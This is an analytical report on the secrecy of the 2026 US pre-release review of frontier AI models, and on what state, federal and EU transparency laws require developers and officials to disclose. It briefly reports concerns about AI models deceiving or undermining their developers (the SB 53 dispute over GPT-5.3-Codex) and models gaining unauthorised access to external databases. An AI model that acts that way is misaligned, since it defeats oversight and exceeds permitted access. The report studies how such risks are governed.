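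## What has the United States disclosed about its pre-release review of frontier models?

The US government set up a review of frontier models in 2026. The order that created the review is public, but the detailed rules, the organisations that get early access and the reasons for each decision are secret. The FDA publishes a long file on every new active ingredient it approves, but the government has published no comparable file on any frontier model. Much of what outsiders know about the review comes from unnamed officials and from a list of documents that the government refused to hand over.

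### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as covered frontier models, but must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Because the threshold concerns cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the order.

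Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners receive the model. During that time, the government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Under another clause, the order gives no one a right to enforce it against the government in court. The order does not require officials to publish the framework, take comments, give reasons or record their contacts with developers. Only the benchmarking process has to be classified, so officials are not required to keep the framework secret.

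### Why critics call it a licence

The White House said in a social media post, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, that it was not overseeing AI models and called such oversight government overreach. But critics call the review de facto licensing, largely because of what happened to two companies that June.

On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stopped worldwide. This account comes from the *Complaint* (2026) that opened a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. According to the complaint, the government had never before used that export-control power to restrict access to an AI model. Mythos 5 came back first for a group of trusted partners, whom the government has not named. The office lifted its controls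 on both models on 30 June.

Accounts agree that the suspension ran from 12 June to 30 June, but some put it at 18 days and others at 19, which counts both the first and last days. Eighteen is the better figure for how long the controls lasted. Some trusted partners waited less than that for Mythos 5, and other customers may have waited slightly longer.

OpenAI's case involved no public order. In late June, OpenAI limited its new models to government-vetted partners at the government's request, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which cites a CNBC report. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) describes a two-week gated rollout of GPT-5.6 and puts the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100.

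Both events predate the framework, but they affect how a developer will understand the word "voluntary". A company that declines the review breaks no rule, but it now knows that another part of the government can take its model off the market within 90 minutes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) uses the same label. The law firm Ropes & Gray argues more cautiously that voluntary schemes which attract most of an industry tend to become a standard everyone is expected to meet.

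The review only partly resembles a licensing system, which stops a company from selling a product until an official agrees. Anthropic's models were already in use when the government intervened. Nobody outside the programme knows what would happen to a developer that refused a review, but the pressure on the largest developers to take part is probably strong. Whatever the review's legal status, an official who can delay a release for weeks has a valuable favour to grant.

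### From the preview to the lawsuit

The administration finished the framework around 1 August, the order's deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official confirmed this to reporters on 3 August but would not describe the framework's contents. Protect Democracy quotes the official as adding that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

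The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies. These included Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, an article for the conservative news site The Daily Signal. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds Nvidia and reports that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. Semafor reports that officials also told the companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

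The following details all come from unnamed sources who spoke to reporters, including people briefed at the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework apparently doesn't define "state of the art" clearly. Protect Democracy summarises further reports that the government would hold the model in a high-security environment for 30 days, restrict access by the developer's own employees and log each use. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review, which could make it hard to tell who was responsible for a decision. Open models are exempt, though officials told companies they were considering including them.

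On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from the US government. It requested the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the programme, but not the classified benchmark. It also requested the same records about GOLD EAGLE, a software-vulnerability clearinghouse created under the same order.

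The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records. One of the records was a seven-page document that the administration had finished less than three weeks earlier. The White House science office wanted the request delivered by another route, and the other two agencies did not acknowledge it within ten days. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September and asked the court to order them to release any non-exempt records by the end of the month. It argued that new models were going through the review every few weeks, so records released on an ordinary timetable would arrive too late to be useful.

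On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump urging him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories included Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left, and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts of the framework, but not its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

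### Thirty records, all withheld

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, sent a letter refusing to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) described the letter in detail. The letter came with a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it.

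| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national security. Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information, and the government argued that the partners' names came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 protects certain internal communications, including advice to the president, discussions before a decision and exchanges with lawyers.

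The government's grounds for withholding the framework itself look the most open to challenge. In August an official implied that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government claimed that disclosing it could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the document in between, which US rules allow under extra conditions, or the August official may have spoken loosely. The 2015 Act mainly protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, so it is an odd basis for withholding rules the government wrote for its own programme.

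Exemption 5 also does not fit the framework easily. Its protection for discussions before a decision does not normally cover the final policy. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, told Mitchell that final agency decisions of this kind were "textbook public records". The presidential communications privilege gives the government a better argument because it can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013), a federal judge refused to apply it to a directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely within the government. Disclosure of this framework extended beyond the government, because officials went through it with outside companies.

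The government also claimed it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is hard to believe in the case of the framework, which presumably repeats some terms the order had already made public, such as the 30-day limit. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November, and none seems to have been reported by early December. A judge could still read the records privately before deciding.

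The index shows that officials were already sending companies the names of approved partners on 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September. Its reference to customer lists suggests that developers proposed at least some of the names, which would give them some influence over which of their customers got an advantage. The draft order was the only record the government identified on its legal authority. The index listed nothing described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE.

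### The testing centre goes quiet

Until the summer, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also published some of its assessments of models. De Mooy writes that, within days of the June order, the administration reportedly directed the centre to stop issuing public reports. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) confirms that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking why in August. The government has not publicly explained the change.

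The Associated Press also reported in November, citing two anonymous former government officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre has no permanent director, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

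Both views could be right, because a better-funded centre might run more tests but have less freedom to report bad results. The loss of its public reports matters most for information capture. A published government test lets outsiders compare a developer's claims with the government's measurements. Without one, they mostly rely on what the developer releases or on evaluators it has agreed to admit.

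### The case for secrecy

The administration has barely argued its case in public, and it did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. Mitchell reports two defences: national security and a framework that is still changing. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* adds the argument that security tests could contain classified information. A defender could use these points to make a much stronger case.

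Publishing details of a review could create security risks if the model can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies use. A published benchmark would show foreign governments what the United States knows how to test for, and a developer could tune its model to score just below the threshold. A list of trusted partners would show hackers which organisations had early access, and they could attack the one with the weakest security. Even the timetable might help a thief learn when a model would be on a government computer.

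Companies can also leave a voluntary programme. If they expect their customer lists and release plans to become public, they may show officials less, leaving the government with less information about dangerous models. The capabilities of new models change every few months, so a published framework might be out of date by the time a small company had built its plans around it.

These are good reasons to hide the test questions and, for a while, the partners' names, but much weaker reasons to hide who conducts the review, what decisions they can make or how a developer can object. In Mitchell's article, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding "how the program works". Agencies regularly revise public guidance, so a document that will change can be published with a date. Partners' names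 become less useful to hackers once everyone can use the model, and the government could then publish many of them, except where an organisation has reason to fear an attack.

The administration chooses to disclose some of its contacts with AI companies. On 3 December it announced that its AI task force had met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic about a separate voluntary accord on safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House statement gave deadlines for the companies to hire outside auditors and set up internal controls. The statement included the date, the companies and the subject, but not what the companies had asked for. Officials have not released even this much about any review of a model.

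### Who gains when only some companies know the rules

The coalition's letter warns that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies could distort the market and "enable regulatory capture". A developer that knows how the review works can plan a release around it and arrange for its best customers to become trusted partners, while a smaller developer may not know whether its model would be covered. Semafor reported a related industry worry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

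*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Semafor, that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the preview. Customers of AI companies face the same problem, and Ropes & Gray points out that a trusted-partner tier could give some companies the most capable models before their competitors get them. A bank that gets a model two weeks early can use it to find and fix flaws in its software, while a rival bank cannot find out how to apply for early access.

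But the arrangement also burdens the established companies. The public lost access to two Anthropic models for 18 days, and OpenAI had to delay a general release. If the reports are right, a covered developer must also restrict its own employees' access to its model for a month. Makers of open models are exempt from the arrangement for now, though one of the largest, Nvidia, attended the preview anyway. The companies that attended therefore have an advantage mostly over other developers of closed models, and it could be small if few of those developers are close to the threshold.

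Secrecy may matter more for how the rules change, because it could lead to information capture. The order directs agencies to design a framework "with AI developers", which could mean that developers help write it or only that they are the other party to it. Either way, they can point out requirements that are expensive or badly worded, and officials will hear very few objections from anyone else. An independent laboratory, for example, cannot point out that a test is too easy if it does not know which tests the framework requires.

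### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. She proposes five questions about the review that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. She published them in early August, and most still had no public answer four months later.

| Question | What De Mooy wants | What was public by early December 2026 |
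|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The types of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the NSA director's procedure | The trigger is advanced cyber capability and the NSA director decides; the threshold is secret |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a legal power and explains why | Up to 30 days of access; nothing on extensions or expiry |
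| Who decides who gets early access, and by what criteria? | Published criteria for eligibility | Officials and the developer choose together; no criteria or names |
| What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? | A written explanation, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority | No appeal in the order, and no right to enforce the order in court |
| What will the public be told, and when? | Yearly figures on reviews and outcomes, unclassified reports to Congress and prompt notice of restrictions | No duty to report anything to the public |

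De Mooy also wants every review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a time-limited delay, with written reasons tied to published standards. That would make favouritism much easier to see, because readers could compare how officials treated two similar models. On the first question, she points out that US export controls have long used public thresholds while keeping the government's assessment methods secret. She suggests that officials who fail to report should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that the programme should eventually expire unless Congress renews it.

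Because her second proposal allows a model's release once the review period ends, a developer gains by answering questions slowly, and an overworked reviewer can approve a model by doing nothing. A better rule might pause the review period while the developer owes the government information, and require a signed decision even for approvals.

The fourth question protects a developer whose model officials have restricted, but gives nobody a way to challenge a lenient decision. The rules on standing in US courts create a similar imbalance. None of the five questions covers who has been talking to the officials, so the government could answer all of them without keeping a contact log.

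### Does the episode show capture?

The Anthropic suspension shows why a contact log would matter. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June that Amazon had raised concerns about safety at Anthropic with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Its concerns may have been sincere and correct, and the report does not establish that they led to the directive. But the public learned only from a journalist that a company with a financial interest had complained about a developer to a cabinet member.

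Officials may have found a real danger in the two models and lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with it. They may have been punishing a company the administration disliked, since TechRadar reports that Trump had tried to blacklist Anthropic. They may also have been acting for one of its competitors. Punishment for political reasons would be an abuse of power but not regulatory capture, because the decision would serve the president rather than the industry. Each explanation would leave different records, such as a failed test, an instruction from the White House or a note of a competitor's request. The government has published neither such records nor its reasons for lifting the controls.

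No public evidence about the Anthropic directive, the GPT-5.6 release or the choice of trusted partners meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The secrecy is only weak evidence of capture, because an intelligence agency with no ties to industry might keep the same things secret out of habit. The harm to Anthropic and OpenAI does not rule out capture, since restrictions on one company can benefit another.

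The episode is better evidence that the safeguards are missing. Officials can grant large favours, the companies that want them have private access, and the centre that used to publish independent results has stopped publishing them. Some records that could expose a bad decision exist, including the 28 messages about trusted partners. But unless a court, Congress or an inspector general obtains them, an official who did a company a favour would have little reason to expect to be found out.

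## What do AI transparency laws make public, and what may be withheld?

Executive Order 14409 leaves publication to officials' discretion, but other laws already require it. California, New York and the European Union make developers of frontier models publish some of what they know about their models' risks, and Illinois has passed a related law. Someone looking for capture would most want to know what officials do with this information, but these laws reveal very little about that and mostly expose the conduct of companies.

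### What each law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they test for and address catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller developers must publish a shorter report, with details such as the model's intended uses.

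Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models inside the company. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights would count only if somebody were hurt or the stolen model caused a catastrophe.

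New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in early 2026, it largely follows SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 is closely related to both laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) Trahan's office wrote for a federal bill that would override all three.

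The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must also give technical documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a full report on each model, normally by the time of release. It publishes a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

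The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, would apply much of California's approach nationally. It would add yearly audits for large developers, and assessments by government-licensed organisations for the very largest.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and safety code | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Framework; transparency report | Training-data summary; summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary | Framework; transparency report; redacted audits and assessments |
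| Given only to government | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Full framework and model report; incident reports; technical documentation | Incident reports; reports on risks from internal use; unredacted documents |
| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Sensitive commercial information; keeping safeguards effective | Similar to California's, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" |
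| Must the company explain a redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | No | Yes |
| Who gets the full version? | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | The AI Office | A new Under Secretary of Commerce; auditors and licensed assessors |
| Public-records requests | Incident, internal-use and employee reports are exempt | No blanket exemption, but the Commission can refuse on several grounds | Licensed assessors' reports are exempt |

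The laws differ most in who receives the unredacted version. California's Attorney General could presumably demand it during an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect a passage that nobody outside the company had seen. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that redacted a publication would have to send the Under Secretary a complete copy. Somewhat inconsistently, another clause of the bill would give the government only a redacted copy of the yearly audit.

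In the EU, people can request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission can refuse to release commercially sensitive material unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. EU courts have let it presume that some types of files, such as those on company mergers, are confidential as a whole, and it may argue that model reports should be treated the same way.

### Redacting a risk report

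Under SB 53, a developer may remove part of a published document only if one of the five grounds in the table makes this necessary. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, unless the explanation would give away the secret. It must also keep the original for five years. No official has to approve the redaction, and readers have no procedure for challenging it.

Suppose a developer has drafted this passage for a transparency report:

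> The model completed 11 of 40 simulated attacks on a hospital network. In nine of them it combined two flaws in a common login program, which the program's maker has not yet fixed. Our filter blocked 96% of requests for help with such attacks. We trained it on 60,000 examples written by our staff, using a new method described below. We gave an outside laboratory four days to test the filter, though the laboratory had asked for ten.

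| Part of the passage | Possible ground | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 40 attacks succeeded | Trade secret, but weakly | Publish; the law specifically requires a summary of results |
| The two unfixed flaws | Public safety | Withhold the details and explain that they describe an unfixed flaw |
| The filter blocked 96% of requests | None that is convincing | Publish |
| How the developer trained the filter | Trade secret | Withhold the method and explain that competitors could copy it |
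| Four days of testing instead of ten | None | No ground for redaction |

The developer could not use the cybersecurity ground to withhold the two flaws, because that ground covers only its own cybersecurity and the flaws are in someone else's program. Once the program's maker had fixed them, the public-safety reason for withholding them would mostly disappear, but SB 53 does not require the developer to restore the text it removed.

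The last row shows a bigger weakness. The developer has no ground for redacting the laboratory's request, but it may not need one. SB 53 requires only a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved, so the developer could write that a laboratory tested the filter for four days and leave out that it had asked for ten. The developer wouldn't have to explain the omission, because it has to explain only what it removes from a published document.

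The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That should prevent the worst omissions. But a summary that left out an evaluator's request for six more days probably wouldn't be misleading enough to break the law, although that request may be the fact a sceptical reader most needs. A list of required entries, including how much access evaluators requested and received, would solve this more reliably than a stricter redaction clause.

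### What officials have to reveal

SB 53 lets a developer release a model without anyone's approval once the developer has published its report. The EU's AI Act also lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, although the Commission can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register and pay a fee, but not to obtain approval. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

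A captured official therefore has no approvals to grant under these laws, but could still favour a company by ignoring an incident report, accepting an excessive redaction or declining to investigate. This is harder to detect than a bad approval because it leaves no decision to examine.

California's law would reveal little about how officials respond to incident reports. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one on reports from employees. Both contain only anonymised and combined information. If the Office received a serious incident report and did nothing, a reader could not identify the company or find out why the Office had not acted. The underlying reports, even their harmless parts, are exempt from the state's public-records law. The legislature justified this exemption by saying that disclosure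 could endanger public safety and impair incident response, and did not mention trade secrets. A journalist could still request officials' emails and calendars, which this exemption does not cover, though other exemptions might.

In the EU, the Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to carry systemic risks. If it acts against a company, it must give that company its reasons. The AI Act does not require the Commission to explain why it accepted a particular model report. The Commission's general rules on publishing meetings may reveal some of its contacts with developers.

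The FRONTIER Act would require officials to disclose more, but mainly when they restrict a model. The Secretary would have to publish the factual basis and main reasons for any final order suspending a model, and explain any redactions. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. But if a licensed assessor warned of an imminent catastrophe and the Secretary decided to do nothing, the bill would not require a written reason. The Secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary, the bill's specialist official, before deciding, but would not have to disclose whether they disagreed.

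The bill also distinguishes final orders from provisional ones, which can last up to 45 days and which the Secretary need not publish. The government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days. If the bill had been in force and officials had acted because of an imminent catastrophic risk, they could have used a provisional order. The Secretary would then have had to publish the reasons for lifting the suspension, but not the reasons for imposing it. If the Secretary had instead let the order lapse, the bill would not have required publishing any reasons.

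Still, the bill would make emergency orders the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An informal request on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge it in court. This would protect companies from secret pressure but, like the appeal De Mooy proposes, would do nothing about lenient decisions.

The bill does give the Under Secretary one real approval power, which is to license assessors and revoke their licences. Developers would gain from having lenient assessors to choose from, so they might direct much of their lobbying at these licensing decisions. The bill requires the Under Secretary to find that each assessor is independent of the AI industry, but not to publish the finding or a log of contacts about it. The bill's general regulations would at least go through notice-and-comment.

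### The first year of SB 53

The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that large developers had begun publishing safety frameworks before the law required it. The law's main contribution was to make a company liable for breaking its own framework. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cyber risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or undermining its developer, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law because those safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

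The group could accuse OpenAI because it could compare two public documents. It could not sue, because only the Attorney General can. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. OpenAI had also written the standard it had to comply with, and it defended itself by explaining what the wording was supposed to mean. A company that may have to defend its conduct against its own standard has good reason to keep the wording vague.

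*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, is the most detailed study of how to carry out SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government the means to check their claims. They think it is a critical first step, but almost a year after it took effect they still treated basic questions as open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Widening the law's narrow definition of an incident is an obvious place to start. Ziosi and colleagues mention models that have gained unauthorised access to external databases, and a developer might not have to report such a break-in under SB 53 if it hurt nobody and the model had not deceived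 the developer. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody was hurt.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text mostly supports this criticism. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version describes a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill. SB 53 does protect employees who report dangers, and they may be the state's best source of information about what a company has withheld.

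The Carnegie report also discloses that, by publication, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53. These job changes show how few people have this expertise and how easily they move between the companies, the government and the organisations that advise it, but not that the report is biased.

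Europe has produced less public evidence. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and it receives their full model reports in confidence. A reader can compare a developer's public summary with its other publications but cannot tell whether the AI Office questioned the full report or asked for changes.

### The federal bills

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its main sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might reach a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). But the bill was still changing in late November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before early January, when a new Congress begins with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues expect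 those majorities to pursue AI policy, though in what form is still unclear (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The bill's effect on disclosure is unsettled. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, described a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. Ten days later her office had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Technology companies have argued for a single national standard, and complying with several different redaction rules would be inconvenient.

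It may be hard to decide which state laws are "more protective". A law that allowed fewer redactions would give the public more information about companies, but a developer could argue that it made dangerous details easier to find. Neither version of the clause would clearly stop a state from making its own officials publish their reasons and contacts. The original clause covers developers' duties, so California could add a contact log for the Office of Emergency Services even if Congress passed the bill unchanged.

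A second bill, H.R. 8094, would require developers of models with over 10 million monthly users to publish their training-data sources, safety-test results and known risks. The Federal Trade Commission would write the detailed rules. The bill's last recorded step was referral to committee on 26 March, according to LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026).

### How much is really a trade secret?

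Developers have a reasonable case for secrecy. A company might spend millions of dollars learning how to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a rival could copy the published method for almost nothing. If competitors got every improvement, companies would have less reason to pay for the next one. They might also tell officials less, including under the voluntary federal review.

US law partly supports this argument. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over test data that Monsanto had submitted to register its pesticides, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them secret and then discloses them. But a company that submits data knowing that the law allows disclosure has no claim to compensation. A legislature that wants AI test results to be public should therefore write disclosure into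 law before developers start submitting them.

Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar argument against another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It claimed the law would take its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had not described its supposed secrets specifically enough.

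Critics reply that companies claim far more secrecy than they need. SB 53 does not define a trade secret, and California's general definition covers almost any information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner tries to keep it secret. A developer could stretch this to cover a failed safety test, since a rival could use the result to win customers.

The record of US chemical regulation suggests that the critics are right to worry. Manufacturers must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that about 95% of these notices contained information that the company claimed was confidential. The EPA had the staff to challenge only about 14 submissions a year, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. Companies evidently made some claims that they were not prepared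 to defend, and they could expect those claims to go unchallenged. Most of the unchallenged claims may still have been sound, because the EPA probably picked the weakest ones to challenge.

SB 53 gives nobody the job of checking redactions, so a company has even less reason to expect a challenge. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials, and state attorneys general who had opted in, ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction in a licensed assessor's report. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the bill allowed the redaction. Journalists, researchers and competitors could not request a review. They could not obtain the report through a freedom-of-information request either, because the bill exempts it completely.

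Congress tightened the confidentiality rules for chemicals in 2016. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, the Environmental Protection Agency must review a sample, and most claims expire after ten years unless renewed. An AI law could adopt the same rules with a much shorter expiry period, since few secrets about a frontier model are worth much to a competitor after two years. It could also exclude safety test results from trade-secret protection, while still protecting the methods used to build safeguards. Some results would have to stay secret because publishing them would be dangerous, but the company would have to justify the redaction on that ground.

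## Which facts about weights and dangerous capabilities can be published safely?

A regulator can publish far more of a safety file that a company calls confidential if it reviews each item separately than if it must release or withhold the whole file. Such a file usually contains several kinds of information, which could include test scores, working attacks on the model's safeguards, details of the company's security and ideas that a competitor would like to copy. Some of this would help a criminal immediately, some would help only a rival, and much of it would help neither. The dangerous parts also stop being dangerous at different times.

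### The weights can stay out of the file

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can usually remove its refusals of dangerous requests with cheap extra training. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. The need for secrecy ends only when the developer releases the weights or freely available models become as capable, and a regulator can't predict when either will happen.

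Outsiders lose almost nothing when the weights are kept secret, because nobody can yet reliably tell what a model can do by reading its weights. People find out by running the model, and testers can do that on the developer's computers without receiving a copy. Similarly, the FDA's public file on a drug doesn't include samples of the drug, and readers don't need them. An approval file needs the test results and some way of showing which model produced them, but not the weights.

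### Identifying a file without revealing it

Testers can identify a model with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters and always gives the same 64 for the same file. The word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the h changes only one bit of the file, but the new string begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible strings, so nobody expects to find two different files with the same one.

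The calculation also can't practically be run backwards. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues relied on this in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). They had used an Anthropic model to find thousands of software flaws, over 99% of them unpatched, and wanted credit for flaws they could not yet describe. They published hashes of documents about some of the flaws and promised to publish the documents later, when anyone will be able to check that they produce the same hashes.

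Hashes of short texts need more care than hashes of weights, which are far too large and unpredictable for anyone to guess. If someone knows that a hash stands for the name of a program, they can hash the names of all popular programs and look for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and to reveal the number along with the text.

For each approval, the testers would hash the weights they tested and the regulator would publish the hash. After release, an inspector could hash the weights running on the developer's servers. If the two hashes match, the public is using the version the testers examined. Any further training, even slight, would change the hash.

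Versions of one model can differ a good deal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten, and also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, but the result in the second simulation makes that less likely. An approval of "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions unless it was tied to a hash of the one tested.

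A new hash shows that the file has changed, but not whether the change matters. Storing the same weights in a different number format changes the hash, but the model may behave almost identically. The regulator therefore needs a rule for small changes, such as requiring a new hash and a short repeat of the main tests. Carlini and colleagues point out that a hash doesn't prove what a file contains, and the file could even be empty. Someone trustworthy has to calculate the hash from the right file.

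The weights are also only part of what the public uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. A hash of the weights alone might not distinguish the version for general use from the less restricted one. The regulator should publish separate hashes for the weights, the filters and any standing instructions, so readers can see which part has changed.

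### The security around the weights

A description of a developer's security could save a thief months of work if it named the software, the network layout or the employees with access. But outsiders need to know whether officials approved a model that a competent thief could easily steal, because whoever has the weights can ignore most of the other safeguards.

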